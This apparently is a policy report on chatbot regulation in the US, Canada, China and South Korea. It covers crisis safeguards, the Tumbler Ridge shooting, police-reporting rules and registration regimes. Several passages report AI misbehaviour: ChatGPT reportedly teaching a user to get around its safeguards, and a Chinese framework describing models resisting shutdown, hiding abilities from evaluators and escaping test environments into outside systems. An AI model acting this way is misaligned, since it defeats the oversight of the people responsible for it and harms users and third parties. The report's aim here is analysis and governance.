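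Two groups with different outlooks oppose the current proposals. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls age verification and blanket bans ineffective ideas carried over from social media, and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. In *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, McKinney (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objects that the House package is an attempt to control people's web browsing and private messages.

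American courts have not settled how free speech law applies to chatbots. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which helps supporters of the GUARD Act. But a general chatbot mostly produces material that children may lawfully read, so an age check on every user is harder to justify. However, a federal judge in the Setzer case declined in May 2025 to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at that early stage. The case settled before an appeal court could rule.

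The privacy objection is strongest against universal identity checks and weakest against duties that protect users of every age, because a chatbot doesn't need to know a user's age to recognise a suicidal message and respond well. Since adults have died too, lawmakers can require reliable crisis responses for all users without first settling the argument about age checks. Rules that adults wouldn't accept for themselves, such as a ban on romantic role-play, would still need some form of age check.

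### Evidence that the safeguards work

There is little direct evidence that telling people they are talking to a machine prevents harm, and the Setzer case gives some reason to doubt it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that he knew his companion wasn't a real person, and that a message above his chats said everything the characters wrote was made up. One case can't show that notices never help, but it suggests that a user can know a chatbot isn't a person and still become attached to it. Reminders to take a break more plausibly have an effect, at least on session length. OpenAI made these reminders more frequent for teenagers in July 2026.

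There is better evidence that companies can improve what a chatbot says in a crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by about three-fifths. Clinicians who judged 630 responses found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that such failures had fallen by 65% in real use.

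OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong and said the error rates didn't represent ordinary use, so ABC7 News misread the 91% as meaning that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. The results are also limited because OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In addition, the study covered only the chatbot's answers, not what happened to the people who received them.

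A year later, outside testers gave a much less favourable assessment. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. After the launch, the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most serious types of harm. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others had become worse.

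The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, but none triggered an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations did. OpenAI replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that linked accounts take several hours to activate and that the testers hadn't waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the tests, answered that several accounts had been linked for longer and still hadn't triggered an alert.

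Both sides have interests at stake. OpenAI sells the product, and the institute belongs to a group that campaigns for children's online safety and takes money from industry, including some of the companies it evaluates. OpenAI's objection could explain some of the missing alerts, but not the missed referrals, which are visible in the chat itself. Those results don't contradict OpenAI's earlier figures, since the two teams used different prompts, standards and versions of the model.

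An alert also has to reach someone in time. A small OpenAI team that reviews disturbing chats can't keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. More reviewers would help, but they would also read more private conversations, many of them flagged by mistake.

OpenAI could resolve much of this disagreement by publishing its own error rates. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists information missing at launch, including how often the system fails to send an alert, how long alerts take to arrive and how well it detects teenagers who give a false age. California's first annual reports, due from July 2027, need not include any of these numbers. The FTC could demand them now, and so could a European auditor if the Commission designated the whole of ChatGPT under the DSA.

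## Canada and the question of reporting dangerous users to the police

California and New York require chatbot operators to respond when a user mentions suicide, but not to alert anyone. Canada is debating the harder question of whether a company should call the police when a user seems likely to kill someone else. The debate began after a mass shooting by a teenager whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned nearly eight months earlier.

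### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed six people at her former school before killing herself.

OpenAI's abuse-detection systems had flagged her account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her to the RCMP.

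OpenAI's standard for referring a user to the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Geist's *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). In a lawsuit filed in September, British Columbia alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled the recommendation.

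OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. Once the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, and it gave the police that account too. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed her.

Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home several times over her mental health, and had seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A relative said the guns were returned about a month before the shooting. If so, a warning from OpenAI might have given the police a reason to keep them. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school, though a court filing in November disputes this.

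### A looser standard

OpenAI explained its new approach in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that it had made its criteria "more flexible" with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. Under these criteria, she wrote, the company would have referred the account it banned in June.

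According to the letter, the work with experts took place "several months" earlier, so at least some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If OpenAI had rechecked its old bans under the new criteria, it might have reported the attacker in time.

O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated system's thresholds. Solomon then announced that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and refer any that met the new standard. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. According to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Solomon said Altman had told him the reassessments were already under way, and he asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute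 to assess the new protocols.

All of these changes are voluntary. OpenAI can tighten or relax its criteria again, and its promises don't bind other chatbot companies.

### Bill C-34

Four ministers had met OpenAI's staff in Ottawa two days before the letter. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly", the government would make them itself, The Logic reported.

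Canada had no AI statute. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to notify a minister when a high-impact system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. It lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. An online harms bill lapsed at the same time, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*.

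The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *C-34*, 2026). The bill regulates chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, though most of the public argument about it concerns its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The same duty covers suicide and self-harm (Sookman, *Canada's Bill C-34*, 2026). Fines could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

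The bill does not require the company to call the police. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP. Companies would also have to publish a digital safety plan describing how and how often they escalate serious risks to the police. *Bill C-34*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, says this requirement applies to every type of regulated service, and so to chatbots.

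The version of the disclosure rule for online services, quoted in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, requires companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any". A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The same clause refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury, and does not mention imminence. If the Commission adopted that wording in its guidelines, the guidelines would call for many more referrals than OpenAI's old standard did.

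British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). Geist criticises the decision to leave dozens of key issues to future regulations in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026).

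C-34 was not yet law in early December. The House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. But the guidelines on calling the police can't appear until the regulator exists, and in October the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had no timeline for setting it up, according to Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*.

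### The court cases

Courts may rule on OpenAI's conduct before the Commission writes anything. Victims' families first sued in April 2026 and filed thirty more lawsuits in September. British Columbia also sued that month, in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting. A ruling for them could lead chatbot companies to report more users, even without a new statute.

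British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. The company is challenging the order, according to the Canadian Press report *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, reported an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the attacker, in their conversations, how to get around its own safeguards. That is a reason to fix the product, whatever the rule on reporting users to the police.

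### Four possible rules

Parliament could choose among several rules, or combine them. The table applies each to the account OpenAI banned in June 2025.

| Rule | Probable effect in June 2025 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report imminent threats | None, if the law used OpenAI's old standard | Companies that fear penalties may report harmless users |
| Permission to report | None, because OpenAI already believed it could make a referral | Each company sets its own standard |
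| Duty to keep records | No warning, but investigators could check the decision later | Companies store more sensitive conversations |
| Reports to a specialised body | Outside experts might have judged the risk differently | Another organisation holds files on people who may have done nothing wrong |

The effect of a duty to report depends on whether it covers only imminent threats. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban. US prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, and allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025. There may have been no imminent plan to find in June. A law that did not require imminence could have covered this case, but also a great many people who write about violence and never commit any.

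Permitting companies to report dangerous users to the police changes little, since Canada's federal privacy law already lets them disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life. A clearer rule could still help by protecting companies from lawsuits over honest mistakes.

A duty to keep records would be most useful if a regulator checked a sample of the cases companies chose not to refer. The regulator could then find out whether a company was applying its own standard, without waiting for a death. C-34's published totals wouldn't show this, because they count only the referrals a company made.

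The argument for a specialised body is that neither a software company nor a local police station is well placed to judge a disturbing chat. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to the legal clinic CIPPIC. Such a body could also combine reports from several companies. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had built a game simulating a shopping-mall shooting on Roblox and posted on a forum for violent videos. Someone who saw this activity as well as the chats might have worried more than someone who saw only the chats. But the body would need to work quickly and at all hours to avoid delaying the few urgent cases.

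### Therapists and child abuse images

Therapists have faced a similar problem for fifty years. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later.

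Canada's Supreme Court was more cautious in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality when the danger to an identifiable person or group was clear, serious and imminent, but did not impose a duty to warn.

The comparison with therapists supports limits on confidentiality, but it doesn't show that a chatbot company can apply them well. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and may be able to arrange treatment. OpenAI's reviewers see only text from someone who could be planning an attack, writing a thriller or trying to provoke a reaction from the chatbot. They often have no identifiable victim to warn, which leaves the police as the main option.

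Platforms' duty to report child sexual abuse material is closer in scale. Canadian law requires internet services to report this material when they learn of it, and American companies report it to a national clearing house, which passes the reports to the police. But possessing these images is a crime, and software can match many of them against known copies. A violent message, by contrast, is often legal, and its meaning depends on what the writer intends to do.

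### Half a million false alarms

Planned killings are much rarer than the suicidal crises that chatbot companies also try to detect, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them, one in a million, are planning a deadly attack. All the figures in this example are invented. The company's software catches 90% of the people planning attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones.

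| Stage | Users planning an attack | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 500 | 499,999,500 |
| Flagged by software | 450 | About 500,000 |
| Referred to the police | 405 | About 5,000 |

Only about one in 1,100 of the users the software flags is dangerous. For half its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 1.1 million harmless users.

Human review greatly raises the share of real planners among the people reported, to about one in 13. It is also affordable, since at ten minutes per case, fewer than 50 full-time reviewers could handle a year's alerts. But the police would still receive about 5,000 reports on innocent people, and 95 planners would go unreported. The example may also overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because realistic fiction that the software wrongly flags could mislead a person too.

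The company might fear a fine and tell its reviewers to refer more doubtful cases. If they then refer 95% of the real cases but dismiss only 95% of the false ones, the police would learn of about 22 more planners and 20,000 more innocent people, or roughly 900 innocent people for each extra planner.

A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot pauses and offers a crisis line, as C-34 requires, but far more if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in distress. The threshold for calling the police should therefore be much higher than for interrupting a chat.

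### Privacy

*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times opinion article also posted on a Canadian legal advocacy group's website, warns that companies would increasingly monitor users' conversations and disclose them to the police. The government says the bill wouldn't require services to monitor all harmful content, and clause 12 of the *Safe Social Media Act* is headed "Proactive search of content not required".

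That reply is only partly convincing. A chatbot can't interrupt a user who talks about killing someone unless software checks the conversation for such talk. But OpenAI was already scanning chats in 2025, before the bill existed, so for its users C-34 would change what happens after a detection more than whether their chats are scanned.

Compulsory reporting also raises a constitutional problem. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable searches by the state. If a law made companies search private chats and hand the results to the police without a warrant, a court might treat those searches as the state's own. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on the bill's compatibility with the Charter, lists this protection among the rights the bill engages. Voluntary referrals carry less constitutional risk, which may be one reason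 for relying on guidelines.

Geist prefers transparency to a reporting mandate. Publishing the criteria for reporting would let users know when a company might report them and let outsiders debate the threshold. A careful attacker might also learn what to leave out, so a company could reasonably publish its general standard and keep the details of its detection methods secret.

The hardest objection to answer is that people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them. Some would lose a chance to be steered towards help, and others would move to a model running on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Nobody knows how large either group would be. The Tumbler Ridge attacker returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her, so at least some dangerous users will keep using a service that they know monitors them.

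## China: registration, content reporting and user protection

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under them, a company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must take steps such as warning the user or suspending the service, keep records and inform the authorities. It must also report illegal content that its model produces. Canada is still debating when a chatbot company should report a user to the authorities.

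The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services) with six other government bodies in 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a developer could run a very powerful model in-house without owing any duty under these rules. A company that sells access to its model through an API counts as a provider.

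### Registration before launch

A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. These duties depend on the service's possible effect on society, with no threshold for training compute or revenue. A start-up's chatbot may therefore have to meet these requirements, while a much more capable model that only its developer uses does not.

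In practice, a generative AI product needs two filings. The company files the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Pi, Li and Singh (2026) write in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that the first filing concentrates on how the service affects its users, and the second on the model itself, including its training data and safeguards.

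The company submits details of its business, its product and how the algorithm works, and a security self-assessment. For a large model, it must also cover security throughout the model's life, testing and keyword blocking. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to do the tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's 31 categories of risk, which range from banned content and discrimination to unreliable service. Under the standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. The standard is only a recommendation, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it.

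An app that calls a model already on file goes through a simpler registration with the local office. Both lists have grown quickly.

| Running total | Generative AI services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and the second from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The regulator accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Apps must show users which model they run on and its filing or registration number.

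Pi and colleagues classify China's filing system, *beian*, as approval before launch, although the word suggests simple record-keeping, because a company that fails to meet the requirements may be unable to release its product. The EU asks developers of the most capable models to notify it but does not require them to get its approval. Chinese officials have the most influence before launch, when a company needs their approval, and they can also identify the company behind each service before anything goes wrong.

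One drawback of China's registration system is that a company may have to wait for an official's decision while a foreign rival releases its model. A check at launch also can't reveal abilities that users discover months later, though China partly deals with this by requiring companies to update their filings within 10 to 20 working days of a change. The public learns little more than who developed a system and what it is for, so outside researchers can't judge how thorough the checks were.

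Some local governments also use registration to attract AI companies. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for each registered algorithm. Pi and colleagues did not try to measure whether the register makes AI safer. The totals count the companies that have completed the procedure and do not measure how many dangerous products it stopped.

### Illegal content, complaints and inspections

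The rest of the Interim Measures apply once a service is running. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which reproduces the China Law Translate version, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and to remove it. The provider must then correct the model, for example by training it further, and report to the authorities.

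Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. The two duties cover very different events. In China, if a chatbot writes a banned political slogan for one user, the output is reportable even if nobody is hurt. Advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine may not be reportable unless the advice breaks a law.

The measures set no minimum severity for these reports and no deadline beyond a requirement to act promptly. If a chatbot gave 100 million answers a day and its company later found illegal content in one in a million, the rule, read literally, would require the company to report 100 answers a day. Officials could hardly investigate them all, so companies and regulators must be using some informal standard of seriousness.

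*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the final measures with an earlier draft, which was stricter. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate, and to retrain a model within three months so that it did not repeat prohibited content. The final measures call for effective steps to improve the data, and they drop the three-month limit. This is more realistic, because engineers can reduce the technology's errors but not eliminate them.

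Providers must also give the public an easy way to complain, publish how long a reply will take and tell complainants the outcome. During an inspection, they must explain the source, size and type of their training data, the rules their staff used to label it and how the algorithm works, and give inspectors any technical help and data they need. The officials involved must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

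Chinese inspectors' power to ask for technical support is broader than the EU's in one respect, because they don't first have to find a company's documents insufficient. It is also less precise, because the Chinese measures don't specify whether inspectors may run tests on the model or examine its weights. A Chinese company is unlikely to refuse a request and ask a court to decide.

Enforcement extends well beyond registered companies. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The product count is several times the number of services and apps on both official lists, so many products were probably operating without registration.

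### Reporting a cyber incident within hours

The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, a separate set of rules in force since 1 November 2025, set some of the shortest reporting deadlines in the world. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident and most others have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). These deadlines apply only to the more serious incidents, according to PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026). Examples include a leak of personal data on more than a million people, or direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $750,000).

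A company that doesn't yet know the cause of an incident can report what it knows and add the rest later. It must file a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Officials may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported as required, which is a limited safe harbour.

The measures apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides a service over one, so they cover every company with a public chatbot there, even though they were not written for AI. They define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system or the data and applications in it, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The regulator's explanation, in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, lists attacks, software defects and human causes among the possible origins.

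If thieves stole the weights of a Chinese developer's best model, the loss would easily exceed 5 million yuan, so the developer would probably have four hours to report it. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days. If the Chinese developer's chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the Chinese measures would not apply, because the incident would not have harmed a network or data.

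An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be harder to classify. The company whose servers the agents entered would have to report a sufficiently serious breach, and could have to do so within four hours of discovering it. The agents' developer might have to report damage to its own systems, but it is less clear that it would have to report what its agents did to another company's systems, even though it could identify the intruder.

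The CAC defends the measures because early reports help contain the damage, it says, and notes similar duties in the United States, the EU, Australia and India. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) adds that other laws already required reporting and that the new measures mainly supply the details.

### Chatbots that act like people

China's rules on companion chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other departments on 10 April 2026.

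The draft rules on human-like AI interaction services, published in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final rules, translated in full in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), are narrower because they require the emotional interaction to be continuous. They don't apply to customer service, question-answering, work assistants or educational tools, as long as these don't offer continuous emotional interaction.

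Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the final duties article by article. Providers must make clear that the user is talking to AI and display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. The firm lists the reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of excessive dependence. When a user asks to leave, the provider must let them do so at once, without the character pleading for them to stay.

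In a crisis, Chinese law goes beyond the hotline referral that California and New York require. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If someone's life is in danger, or the user faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The final version, as Latham & Watkins summarizes it, requires the provider to "intervene" but does not specify how, so companies may have more freedom to rely on software.

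Contacting a relative could save a user who has confided only in the chatbot. It could also harm a user whose family endangers them, and some people will tell a chatbot less if it might contact their family.

The rules for children are much stricter than those for adults. No provider may offer a minor a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must take measures to identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

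Providers must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC before launching a human-like service or adding such a feature to an existing one. They must send another when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when new technology changes it significantly. The assessment must cover users' ages, how long they spend on the service, and how the service detects and handles emergencies. Before listing an app, app stores must check that its provider has completed this procedure.

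The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. By comparison, California can fine a large frontier developer $1 million under SB 53. But the Chinese authorities can also stop a service from accepting new users or shut it down, which most companies would fear more than either fine.

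A CAC official quoted in Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) says the measures are meant to promote the sound development of these services, whose risks include emotional dependence. The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures define key concepts poorly and don't separate the duties of companies that serve users directly from those of companies that supply the technology. They also object to classifying vulnerable people by a single criterion and want providers to consider a user's mental state. A lonely 35-year-old with severe depression may need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old, who receives extra safeguards because of their age.

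### Loss of control

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed Chinese document on extreme risks, but it has no legal force of its own. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance. The framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles and calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, though the passage names no company.

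The framework also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can predict or control, and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Experts explaining the framework in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. One of them, Wang Zhiwei of a technical centre under the CAC, acknowledged that China still lacked routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

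Zhang and colleagues classify the framework's earlier versions as non-binding guidance, and the third version comes from the same standards committee. A developer that ignored its advice on shutdown would not break a law. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies are also advisory. They sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend continuous monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

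Binding law contains less about these dangers. The revised Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI "risk monitoring and assessment", in the translation quoted by *Boiling the Frog* (2026), but this provision does not impose a reporting duty on developers. Ethical review rules from March 2026 come closer by requiring organisations to set up ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks, and to obtain an expert review for certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

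On 6 November 2026, China's industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents, reported by Zhou (2026) in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. It calls for risk assessments and improved testing before such devices may connect to telecoms networks, and for expert review before a company adds an agent through an online update. This is a small correction to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a legal comparison from October, which concluded that the Chinese regime did not cover agents at all. The notice concerns consumer devices, so it would not cover a laboratory that tests hacking agents on its own servers.

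China had no national AI law as of November, but the government's planning agency promised to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards for models that cross a dangerous threshold, much as California and the EU's Code do. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, had already made a voluntary commitment in December 2024 to test models before release.

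### Safety and political control

Chinese law focuses first on what a model tells the public, while Western laws on frontier AI concentrate on deaths, large financial losses and loss of control. The Interim Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a single article of the rules on human-like chatbots bans both content that incites subversion of state power and the encouragement of suicide. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes, but they think the existing assessments could be extended to cover catastrophes too.

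Officials justify the system on the grounds that development and security deserve equal weight. The stated aims of the Interim Measures include protecting national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens. Officials also present the system as tolerant of experiments. The new framework, for example, proposes regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies can try out a technology under supervision and correct mistakes.

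Parts of this rationale are convincing. A chatbot can spread a false rumour to millions of people during a flood, and even a government that isn't authoritarian might want to know who runs it. The protections for children address harms that American families have sued over. But the same duties make companies censor lawful political discussion on the state's behalf, and refusing to answer a student's question about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square does not make the student safer.

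The overlap also makes China's results hard to judge. When the CAC reports that it removed 6 million pieces of illegal information, readers cannot tell from the total how many were fraud or sexual images of children and how many were political criticism. Another government could require registration before launch but assess models only for dangers such as cyberattacks, leaving out China's content rules. It would still have to settle how officials make their decisions and whether a company can appeal. China publishes too little about its refusals to offer much guidance on either.

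## South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom: lighter duties on model developers

For general-purpose models, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have no equivalent to China's power to keep a chatbot off the market until officials accept its filing. South Korea has legislated safety duties for the largest models but has suspended the penalties. Japan asks companies to cooperate, and the United Kingdom tests the models that developers choose to share.

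### South Korea: three conditions and a small fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's duties on model providers had already applied for nearly six months, so Asia News Network's headline, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, is overstated. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act into three sets of rules: transparency for generative AI, safety for frontier models, and broader governance duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the rules apply both to developers and to companies that build services on AI.

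Article 32 sets out the safety duties for frontier models. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations of training compute, the same figure as in California. Under the decree, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology, and its risks must be likely to have a wide and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The duties apply only if a system meets all three conditions, whereas a model that crosses the EU's compute threshold counts as risky there unless its provider can show otherwise.

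A developer that meets all three must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not require a separate report on each incident, so no deadline of 72 hours or 15 days applies. If a developer's agents broke into a hospital network in Busan, the developer would have to follow its own response plan, but the ministry might first learn of the break-in from a routine submission.

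These duties have probably not applied to anyone yet. Korean officials reportedly said when the law took effect that no model, domestic or foreign, met all the conditions. However, Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and GPT-6 Astra are both well above the compute threshold. Officials could hardly argue that GPT-6 Astra falls short of the state of the art, so any case for excluding it would have to rest on the risk condition. As of early December, the ministry does not appear to have named a qualifying model.

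The largest models come from abroad, so the Act requires big foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. The decree sets revenue and user thresholds, including one of a million daily users in South Korea. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the requirement would apply to both companies. The representative submits the safety results and gives the ministry a contact who is subject to Korean law.

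If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect the company's premises and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. Unlike the EU's law, the Act doesn't explicitly give the regulator power to test the model.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. That is about a fiftieth of the maximum in California. A company can be fined for failing to tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a representative or ignoring a corrective order. A developer that never submitted its safety results would therefore be fined only if the ministry investigated and issued an order, and the developer then disobeyed it.

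Asia News Network reported that the South Korean government would carry out no investigations and impose no sanctions until at least 22 January 2027, a grace period of at least a year that it might extend. The duties are already binding, and Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend them too. Companies therefore have to comply this year, but they risk very little if they don't.

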